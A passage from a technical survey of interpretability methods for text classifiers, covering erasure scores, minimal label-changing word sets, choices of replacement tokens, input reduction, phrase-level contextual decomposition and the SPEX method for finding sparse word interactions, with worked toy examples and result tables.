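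The remedy is to erase several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A review of 120 words has 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples. An analyst can erase likely duplicates together, such as all the words of praise, or use a search method.

### The smallest set of words that changes the label

One such search looks for the fewest words whose removal changes the model's decision. If D is a set of words from the text e, and L is the label the model assigns, the task is to

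minimise |D| subject to L(e without D) ≠ L(e)

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, had already defined a similar explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. A set is minimal if removing only some of its words would not change the label. It need not be the smallest such set, since one minimal set may contain five words and another only two.

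Their search starts by erasing each word on its own. It then takes the word whose erasure moved the score furthest towards a change of label, tries erasing it together with each of the other words, and continues from the best combination found so far. For a linear classifier, this is certain to find a smallest set of words whose erasure changes the label. On web pages that advertisers wanted to screen for adult content, the sets often had about a dozen words.

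The guarantee fails when words are redundant. Suppose a review contains "great", "wonderful" and "pleasant", that "pleasant" adds 0.5 to scorer B, and that the text counts as positive if the total is above 1. The full text scores 2.5. Erasing "pleasant" lowers this to 2, while erasing either of the other words changes nothing, so the search erases "pleasant" first and then has to erase the other two before the label changes. Erasing only "great" and "wonderful" would have been enough, since the remaining score is 0.5. Martens and Provost provide a final step that drops unnecessary words from a set, which would solve this case, though they never needed it in their experiments.

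Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. A second network, the policy, decides for each word whether to remove it. The sentiment model then classifies what is left. If the label changes, the policy receives a reward of 1/|D|, where D is the set of removed words, so removing two words gives a reward of 0.5 and removing ten gives 0.1. If the label stays the same, the reward is zero. The policy tries many random choices, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The sentiment model stays fixed throughout.

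The full reward also has a penalty for scattered deletions:

R = (1/|D|) · [1 if the label changes, otherwise 0] − γ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the policy removes word t and 0 if it keeps it, so the sum counts the switches between keeping and removing within each sentence. This γ is a fixed weight chosen by the analyst. Removing four adjacent words from the middle of a sentence involves two switches, while removing three separate words involves six. With γ = 0.03, the rewards are 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 and 0.33 − 0.18 = 0.15, so the policy learns to remove the longer phrase. The penalty makes the result easier to read, but the removed set is no longer the smallest one. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) relaxes the goal in another way, by looking for words whose removal causes a large drop in confidence, whether or not the label changes.

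The team tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rate aspects such as service and location from 1 to 5. For each of four aspects, they chose the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the ratings for the other aspects, so that a model could not succeed by judging the overall mood. They compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences.

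In the sample reviews, the erased words were mostly phrases about the right aspect. The sets for the memory network were smaller and cleaner. For the LSTM, the policy had to erase more words, and it sometimes erased passages about other aspects or the hotel in general. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network is the better sentiment model. Their appendix gives the accuracies, in per cent, along with those of a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that here uses only counts of words or word pairs:

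| Classifier | Service | Location | Rooms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 40.1 | 53.8 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| SVM, word pairs | 43.2 | 53.1 | 41.1 | 46.1 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 37.5 | 51.4 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| Memory network | 43.2 | 54.0 | 39.4 | 38.0 |

The memory network beats the LSTM on all four aspects, so the claim that cleaner explanations go with better performance holds for these two models. But two models are very little evidence for a general link. The simpler SVM equals the memory network on service and beats it on rooms and value, but the researchers did not search for its minimal sets. If those sets had been messier than the memory network's, the claim would have failed on rooms and value.

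The comparison of the sets is also informal. It rests on four printed reviews, with no average set size and no count of how often the policy erased text about the wrong aspect. A messy set may mean that the sentiment model relies on irrelevant text, or only that the policy learned badly from that model's representations. Martens and Provost raised the same question about counterintuitive explanations in 2014 and left it open. A small set is ambiguous too. A model whose rating changes when two words are erased may be well focused or fragile, and a change from 3 to 4 counts as much as one from 1 to 5. Training the policy several times on each model, and running an exhaustive search on the shortest reviews, would show how much of the difference between the sets comes from the search.

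## Choosing what replaces an erased word

An erasure score compares a text with a copy that lacks one word, and the analyst has to decide how to make that copy. In the toy scorers, setting a variable to 0 removes the word completely. A real network has no such setting, so the analyst must either shorten the text or fill the gap. If the gap is filled, the score depends on the replacement as well as on the erased word. The copy is also often out of distribution, which means the model never learned a sensible response to it in training.

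*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally brings short texts up to a fixed length, lowered the probability to 0.890. A map based on this erasure would mark the comma as evidence that the sentence is positive.

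### The options

The table shows five ways to erase "hate" from "I hate the movie."

| Replacement | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the word is cut out) | "I the movie." | Breaks the grammar and shifts the later words |
| Zero vector | The sentence with zeros in place of the embedding of "hate" | No word has this embedding |
| Mask token | The sentence with a special "missing word" token | Means something only to models trained with it |
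| Attention switched off | The whole sentence, but no position can draw on "hate" | Needs a model built on attention, and access to its internals |
| Sampled words | "I love the movie.", "I like the movie." and so on, with the outputs averaged | Needs a second model and many runs, and the new words have meanings of their own |

Deleting a grammatical word can make it look decisive. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, imagine a classifier that judges every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice." flips the label and gives "was" a high score. The score is correct for the broken sentence but misleading about how the classifier treats normal ones.

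The mask token is a natural choice for BERT, which learned to fill in masked words before it was trained to classify. Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because a classifier never sees it while learning its own task. Most text generators never train with a mask token, but *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses one to hide "green" in "He is a green hand", and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. That claim is worth testing for each model.

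For generative models, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) switches off attention to the erased token instead. This keeps the other tokens in their positions and avoids splitting the text into tokens again.

Replacements for erased words still vary widely. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) has a language model write neutral substitutes that fit the grammar, because leaving words out can make the generated text erratic. Scores from studies that use different replacements are not directly comparable. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about deletion tests, whose results depend on how the words are deleted.

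### Which replacement disturbs a classifier least

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested all five replacements in the table on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained differently. The tasks were SST-2, the two-class version of the Sentiment Treebank, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each model and task, they trained ten copies with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training data.

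They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every replacement stood in for the same missing tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement.

Using the mask token and switching off attention disturbed the models least. The better of these two beat the third-best option by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than switching off attention. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over sampled words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

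Hase and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy as a sign of how far out of distribution the altered text is for the model. This is reasonable for zeros, which have no content, but less so for sampled words. If 80 per cent of a negative review is erased, a language model may fill the gaps with fluent praise, and a good classifier should classify the result as positive. The low accuracy shows that sampled words are a poor substitute for so much missing text, but it doesn't show that the resulting texts are out of distribution.

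### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase and colleagues argue that people misinterpret scores computed from unnatural inputs. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but when an input is unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the random seed and on the designer's choices, such as the training settings. A more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model, since replacing the words is plainly what changed its prediction.

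Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Erasing the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. Suppose two copies of the model both rate "good" as positive with a probability of 0.95, but one gives the lone mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The importance of "good" is then 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, even if the copies agree on every word in the dictionary. They call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

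Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds erased texts to the training data. Each training text gets a copy with the same label in which only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens remain, chosen at random. In tests with BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on erased texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. They did not train with sampled words because that would have taken too much computation. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

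That is a small burden for someone about to train a classifier. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished model, because retraining produces a different model and the map describes the new one. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that some influence of the seed may remain.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, take a similar approach to image classifiers. They prove, under idealised conditions, that erasure identifies the informative parts of an input only if the model tolerates the chosen replacement in the uninformative parts. Their method adjusts an existing model until it does, while keeping its predictions close to the original ones. Their experiments cover only images, so they don't show how well the method works for text.

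### Averaging over likely words

Kim and colleagues propose averaging over sampled words, which they call input marginalisation. BERT estimates how likely each word w is to fill the gap, and these likelihoods become the weights in an average of the classifier's outputs:

p(y | text without word i) = Σ p(w | rest of the text) · p(y | text with w in position i)

The word's score is the fall in log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), from the original text to this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the researchers save time by ignoring any with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less.

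In the example above, BERT gives "a" a likelihood of 0.009 in the comma's position, and the classifier rates the resulting sentence at 0.977. Replacing the comma with "not" changes the meaning and lowers the rating to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002. If the comma itself had all the remaining likelihood, the average would be 0.978 and the comma would score 0.07, compared with 2.5 when it is replaced with padding.

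On Treebank sentences, words that human raters had marked neutral received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked words one after another, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A smaller area means the top-ranked words mattered more to the classifier. The area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for a token that stands for unknown words.

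However, this test also used BERT to replace the words. *Double Trouble* repeated it with BERT's replacements and with plain deletion, and added maps made by cutting out one word at a time. (e-SNLI is a version of SNLI with human explanations.)

| How the test removes words | Task | Area for maps from sampled words | Area for maps from cutting words out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT replaces them | SST-2 | 0.492 | 0.507 |
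| BERT replaces them | e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Deletion | SST-2 | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Deletion | e-SNLI | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each kind of map scores best when the test removes words the same way the map did, so the advantage that Kim and colleagues found may come from the test.

*Double Trouble* also identifies a flaw in the averaging. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of q, the average includes the original text with weight q, so the change in probability is only (1 − q) times what it would be if the average covered just the other words. In "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a likelihood of 0.979, so about 2 per cent of the effect remains. The score stayed near zero even when the researchers gave the classifier's last layer random weights. Such a score fairly measures what a word adds to what its neighbours already imply, but most readers of a map want to know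 whether the classifier used the word.

The results of Kim and Hase are compatible because they tested different things. Kim and colleagues compared sampled words with only padding and the unknown-word token, not with the mask token or the attention switch that did best in the later study. They also scored words one at a time, so BERT had the rest of the sentence as context, whereas Hase and colleagues removed up to 80 per cent of the tokens, so BERT had to generate most of the text. Sampling can therefore give better maps than padding or the unknown-word token and still be a poor way to remove most of a text.

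The choice of replacement may matter less for maps of single words than this debate suggests. In *Double Trouble*, deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points on three tasks, while deleting about half of the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Deletion is a reasonable default for these maps, as long as the analyst checks a few surprising scores, such as a comma's, with another replacement.

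### Removing sentences instead of words

Removing larger pieces can also keep the altered text natural. Rychener and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words. They used BERT to compute a vector for each passage, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered sets, which is the smallest average distance the vectors of one set must move to match the other. The distance was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing words.

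These figures alone don't show whether 4.1 is small, because the researchers don't report the distance between two sets of unaltered passages. It helps to look at a second experiment, in which they trained a classifier to tell altered texts from originals by their vectors, using encyclopaedia articles, news, product reviews and Reddit comments. The classifier did little better than chance on texts missing one sentence, but much better on texts missing five words. With RoBERTa's vectors, however, it still detected many of the missing sentences.

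Testing combinations of sentences also takes less computation than testing combinations of words. The passages in one of the datasets averaged 138 words in about five sentences, which gives some 10⁴¹ possible subsets of words but only about 34 of sentences. However, the resulting map is coarser. Each text in the Treebank is a single sentence, so removing it leaves nothing to classify, and Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be the better unit for tweets.

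### Input reduction

The previous section described searches for the fewest words whose removal changes a label. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead removed as many words as possible without changing the model's answer. If importance scores are right, the remaining words should be the ones that matter.

Their procedure, input reduction, starts from leave-one-out scores for the predicted answer. To save time, they estimated these scores with gradient times input, which led to the same removals as an exhaustive search. The procedure deletes the word with the lowest score, recomputes the scores and repeats until any further deletion would change the answer. A beam search, which follows up to five alternatives at each step, leaves even fewer words.

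The experiments used three tasks with two-part inputs, and the program shortened only one part. It shortened the question in SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage, and in VQA, where the questions are about images. In SNLI, it shortened the second sentence. On average, 2.27 words remained for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA, and the models were usually about as confident as before. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

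For each task, crowd workers then attempted 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. The last column of the table shows the results after an attempted fix, described below.

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text | Human accuracy, reduced text after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
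| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When workers had to choose between the reduced text and one shortened at random to the same length, they preferred the reduced text only 42 to 62 per cent of the time.

For example, a passage says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program deletes "Broncos" first. No person could then know which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays near 0.9. A leave-one-out map of the full question would also give "Broncos" a low score, which would accurately reflect a fault in the model. Other faults appear only after several deletions, so single erasures miss them. The maps are also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after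 the program deleted one supposedly unimportant word.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. They fine-tuned the models to predict the correct answers on normal texts and to spread probability evenly over the answers on reduced ones. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed, and the average remainders grew to 4.97, 2.20 and 2.87 words. One remainder, "Did", became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not lengthen the remainders. Counterfactual training, by contrast, aims to teach the model to make its best guess from a fragment.

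Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt that overconfidence is the cause. They repeated the experiment on six question-answering datasets with BERT and XLNet, whose confidence should be more reliable. Questions still shrank to between one and three tokens. For BERT on SQuAD, the average length fell from 11.54 tokens to 2.32. In 40 per cent of SQuAD cases, nothing of the question remained, which suggests that the passage alone often determined the answer.

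The remainders also worked better than random fragments of the same length for models trained on other datasets, so a remainder that looks like nonsense to people may still contain useful signals that the model has learned. A simplified version of the fix made the remainders easier for people to understand, but average performance on other datasets fell by 2.7 points.

### Shortening prompts for language models

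Recent work on generative models uses similar procedures with different tasks and stopping rules. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied ten-token prompts that an algorithm had built to make a model produce a particular continuation. They deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. With the model Pythia-6.9B, they could shorten 73.2 per cent of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They could almost never delete the last token. Preserving an exact continuation is a much stricter requirement than preserving a class label, which is probably part of the reason these prompts shrank less than the 2018 inputs that were reduced to one word.

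Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the worked examples in a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas. Their program tried deleting large chunks first and then smaller ones, and kept a deletion only if the formulas for two test cases stayed the same. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed an average of 65.3 per cent of the characters. The explanatory prose disappeared, leaving mostly labels and logical expressions. These are much easier to understand than "did", but the study covers only one task and one set of examples. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), however, reports that pruning clear examples into apparent gibberish can improve a model's performance.

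Large models do not tolerate every kind of deletion. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed whole classes of words from questions. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-5.4 answered 90.8 per cent of the full questions correctly, and 82.8 per cent without articles, prepositions and similar words. Its accuracy fell to 41.5 per cent with only nouns, verbs and numbers left, and to 18.9 per cent with only nouns and numbers. They chose the words to delete by grammatical class, not by the model's own importance scores, so a search like that of Feng and colleagues might remove more words with less damage. The maximum answer length also fell from 400 to 150 tokens over the same steps, which may explain some of the decline.

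## Scoring phrases and the interactions between words

A map of single words gives each word one number, so it cannot show what a combination of words adds. Phrase-level methods also score groups of words, so they can measure the interaction between the words in a group.

### What single-word scores leave out

The interaction is −3 in toy scorer A, where "not" reverses "good", and −2 in toy scorer B, where "wonderful" only repeats the meaning of "great". Because both interactions are negative, a reader also needs the phrase's own score to tell reversal from redundancy.

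Many attribution tools compute Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a joint result among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the word joins the text, over all possible orders of joining. In scorer A, "good" adds 2 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so its value is 0.5. The value of "not" is −2, and each word in scorer B has a value of 1. These values all match the integrated gradients, and each word again receives half of the interaction.

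This division loses information. The additive scorer s = 0.5g − 2n has no interaction, but it also gives "not good" a score of −1.5, with Shapley values of 0.5 and −2, so its map is identical to scorer A's. The two scorers still differ, because this one scores "good" alone at 0.5 and scorer A scores it at 2. No colouring of the two words can show which scorer produced the map.

With more words, the interaction between two of them can depend on the rest. Suppose scorer A gets a third variable, v, for "very":

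s = 2g − 0.5n − 3ng + vg − 0.5nvg

Now "very good" scores 3 and "not very good" scores −1. The interaction between "not" and "good" is −3 without "very" and −3.5 with it. A method for real texts must therefore specify which other words are present when it measures an interaction, or average over the possible combinations of those words.

### Contextual decomposition

One could score a phrase in a real network by erasing it or by running the network on the phrase alone, but both methods give the network an unusual input. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition, which runs an LSTM on the intact sentence and tracks how much of the LSTM's state comes from the chosen phrase.

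It begins by splitting the hidden state and the memory into two parts at every step:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The β parts contain what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ parts contain everything else, including any effect that involves both the phrase and another word. All four parts are zero before the first token.

The gates make the split difficult. A gate adds up contributions from the current embedding, from the two parts of the previous hidden state and from a constant, then squashes the total with a curved function. Because of the curve, the squashed total is not the sum of the squashed contributions. The method therefore adds the contributions in every possible order and averages the change that each one causes, which is the Shapley idea applied inside the network. For tanh and two contributions, y₁ and y₂, the share of the first is

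L(y₁) = ½ · [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ · [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

If y₁ is 2 and y₂ is −1, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. There are never more than four contributions, so there are at most 24 orders to consider. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they used only the orders in which the constant comes first.

Once the gates are sums, the products in the memory update can be multiplied out. For example, ignoring constants, the input gate might get 0.5 from the phrase and 0.2 from the other words, while the new material gets 0.6 from the phrase and −0.4 from the other words. The update then adds (0.5 + 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.14 to the memory. The product of the two phrase terms, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, goes to β. The other three products involve other words and add up to −0.16, which goes to γ. When constants are included, a phrase term multiplied by a constant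 counts towards the phrase, but the product of two constants does not.

The method treats the forget gate similarly. If a word outside the phrase changes how much of the phrase's memory survives, the method counts that change in γ. To get the new hidden state, it divides tanh(cₜ) into two shares and multiplies both by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues also tried splitting the output gate but found no improvement.

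After the last token, each class score is w·β + w·γ, where w is the class's weight vector and w·β is the phrase's score for that class. With two classes, the researchers plotted the difference between the phrase's two scores. The interaction in "not good" is the phrase's score minus the scores of "not" and "good", as in the toy scorer.

### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

The main example is a Yelp review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite". A logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight, ranked "favorite" in the 93rd percentile for positive sentiment. Gradients, integrated gradients and leave-one-out showed the word as neutral or negative in this sentence. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

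The other methods may also be correct. In "not good", scorer A gives "good" a leave-one-out importance of −1 because removing it raises the score. Contextual decomposition is meant to measure what a phrase contributes before outside words act on it, which would be 2 for "good" in scorer A. That number is more useful for seeing how a sentence's parts combine, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting the word.

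Murdoch and colleagues then looked for the same pattern across the Sentiment Treebank. They selected reviews containing a phrase that made up one to two thirds of the review and that human raters had given the opposite sentiment to the whole. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. The statistic is 0 if the two groups' scores have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The table also shows how well each method's single-word scores correlate with the weights of a logistic regression.

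| Method | Separation of opposing phrases | Correlation for single words |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Integrated gradients came second for single words and last for phrases, where it gave 87 per cent of the positive phrases a negative score. Its phrase scores were sums of word scores, so they included a share of each word's interactions with the rest of the review. The setup may also have worsened its results. The researchers used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores within each review, after what they describe as extended experimentation and advice from the method's inventors.

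To measure the effect of negation in short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", they subtracted the scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole phrase. Contextual decomposition gave clearly different interactions for negations that made a phrase positive and those that made it negative, and both groups lay at the edges of the range for all short phrases. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. This test gives more direct evidence about interactions than the first, since a method that added up word scores would give zero every time. However, the result is shown only as a plot, without a count of how many negations each method got right.

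The β part of the final hidden state is also a vector for the phrase and can be used to compare it with other phrases. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails". This is consistent with the 2015 t-SNE plot in which "not bad" lay near the negative words, because a list of neighbours shows which phrases the model represents similarly, but not whether they are positive or negative.

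### Merging phrases into a tree

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of consecutive words, too many to show. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) built a tree to choose which ones to display. They also extended contextual decomposition from LSTMs to other networks, including the convolutional networks used for images. Scoring one phrase takes about as much computation as one run of the model.

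Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, starts with single-word scores. It puts the highest-scoring words into the tree, then creates candidates by extending each one by a neighbouring word. It ranks the candidates by how much the extension changes the score, adds the best ones and extends those in turn, until the tree includes every word. The display has single words at the bottom and the whole sentence at the top, with each phrase coloured by its score. In "not very good", the search would go from "good" to "very good" to "not very good", which the extended toy scorer would score as 2, 3 and −1.

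The ranking number, which Singh and colleagues call an interaction, is the new phrase's score minus the old one's, so it includes the added word's own effect. Going from "very good" to "not very good" changes the toy score by −4, of which −0.5 is the effect of "not" on its own. A strongly emotional word can therefore rank high even if it doesn't interact with its neighbours. The search needs only a score for each group of words, so it works with other scoring methods too. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes *HEDGE*, another method for text, which builds its tree from the top down.

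One of their trees shows a negative review that an LSTM had wrongly classified as positive. The network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the tree joined the two phrases. The tree therefore shows that the error arose in combining the phrases, which a map of single words could not have shown. It doesn't show why the network combined them badly.

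Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course tested the displays. In one task, they saw explanations from two models and picked the model they thought was more accurate. The weaker model was a copy of the better one with 25 per cent of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy on the Treebank from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent. The students did better than guessing only with the tree and with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between these two displays was not statistically significant. For text, the study therefore supports the phrase scores more than the tree. The tree did best when the students ranked the displays by how much trust they inspired, but this ranking measures plausibility.

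### Scores that depend on the context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, objected that contextual decomposition fails to isolate a phrase from its context. Measuring what "not" and "good" add by combining requires the importance of each word without the other. But the formula for L(y₁) contains y₂, the contribution of the surrounding words. In the example above, the phrase contributed 2 and the other words −1, and the phrase's share was 1.24. If the other words contribute +1 instead, the share falls to 0.60, although the phrase still contributes 2. The version for other networks has a similar fault, because it divides the constants between the two parts according to their sizes.

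Their remedy, sampling and occlusion, averages over many contexts. For each phrase, a language model trained on the same data writes 20 alternatives for the ten words around it. The program runs the classifier on each alternative twice, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place:

importance of p = average over contexts x̂ of [s(x̂ with p) − s(x̂ with padding instead of p)]

The method works with any classifier, but it requires 40 runs per phrase. A full binary parse tree for a 20-word sentence has 39 words and phrases, so scoring them all takes 1,560 runs. Jin and colleagues also built the sampled contexts into contextual decomposition. In both versions, sampling more contexts improved the results. Replacing more of the surrounding words helped at first and then stopped making a difference, which suggests that words seldom interact with distant ones.

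Averaging also slightly changes what the score measures. If "not" occurs in a tenth of the sampled contexts, scorer A gives "good" an importance of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. This score describes how the model usually treats the word near this part of the sentence. It doesn't measure the word's effect in the displayed sentence, and it isn't quite the word's effect alone. Jin and colleagues accept that their scores describe the model's general behaviour more than they explain one prediction.

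They tested the methods on the Treebank by correlating phrase scores with human ratings of the same phrases, and word scores with the weights of a linear classifier. The classifiers had been trained only on whole sentences. GradSHAP is a variant of integrated gradients that approximates Shapley values.

| Method | BERT, phrases | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | LSTM, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the phrase | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
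| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Sampling with contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Sampling and occlusion achieved more than twice the phrase correlation of contextual decomposition on BERT. The gain was much smaller on the LSTM, where running the model on the phrase alone did equally well. By this measure, the sampling may therefore be unnecessary for explaining a small recurrent classifier.

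The team also asked people to rank displays by how much they would trust the model. For BERT's sentiment predictions, sampling and occlusion ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP and the tree version of contextual decomposition. For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, contextual decomposition with sampling ranked higher than the original version.

### Whether agreement with labels shows faithfulness

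These correlations compare a display with people's ratings or a second classifier's weights, not with the model that the display should explain. A program that printed the human ratings without using BERT would have a perfect phrase correlation. The LSTM in this study was wrong on 18 per cent of the sentences, and a faithful display of those errors should differ from the human labels somewhere.

The labels are still useful for detecting gross failures. A classifier that is right 92 per cent of the time, as BERT was here, probably treats most praise as positive, so if a method's scores have almost no relation to sentiment, something may be wrong with the method. But the labels can't show that a method with a correlation of 0.66 is more faithful than one with a correlation of 0.60.

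An experiment in the paper's appendix shows that a score's agreement with labels can differ from its faithfulness to the model. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences plus single words with the labels reversed, so that "good" on its own counted as negative. Its accuracy on sentences did not change. When they ran this model on isolated words and phrases, the correlation fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases. With the two sampling methods, the correlations stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

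The researchers present this as a weakness of running the model on fragments, and it is one for someone who wants to understand predictions on full sentences. But the low scores accurately described what this LSTM does with a single word. Sampling and occlusion never gave the model a word alone, so it agreed with the labels and missed the reversal. A display's faithfulness depends on the kind of input it is meant to describe, and correlation with human ratings isn't enough to establish it.

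Phrase correlations are also a weak measure of how well a method captures interactions. GradSHAP scores only single words and adds up their scores for a phrase, yet it reached 0.60 on BERT, the same as the sampled version of contextual decomposition. Most phrases probably contain no negation or contrast, so adding up the word scores gives a roughly correct phrase score. Correlating the interactions alone would be more informative, which could be done by subtracting the ratings of the parts from the rating of the phrase and doing the same with the model's scores.

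### SPEX: finding a few interactions among many

Phrase methods also miss interactions between words that are far apart unless the phrase includes everything in between. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Earlier methods that tested all combinations worked for only about 20 inputs. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) handled about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter, a property called sparsity.

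SPEX masks many subsets of the words, records the model's output for each and fits a formula that predicts the output from the mask. The formula uses a Fourier transform for yes/no variables:

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|

Here S is the set of words left in the text, and the sum runs over sets of words T. Each coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of the words in T, and subtracted if it contains an odd number. For scorer A, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −0.25 for "good", 1 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair. These reproduce all four scores. For example, the score for "good" alone is 0 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction, −3.

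A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, so SPEX has to find the large ones without computing the rest. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a small number of bins, and it can measure only the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain no more than one of them. SPEX then changes the masks systematically, which flips the sign of a large coefficient in a pattern that depends on the words in its set. Identifying the set from this pattern is like decoding a message sent over a noisy line, so SPEX uses an error-correcting code from digital communications. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other bins and repeats the search.

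With the paper's settings, a 1,000-word text takes roughly 40,000 runs of the model. The runs are independent, so a program can do them in parallel.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well the fitted formula f̂ predicts the model's output on 10,000 new random masks:

R² = 1 − Σ(f̂ − f)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

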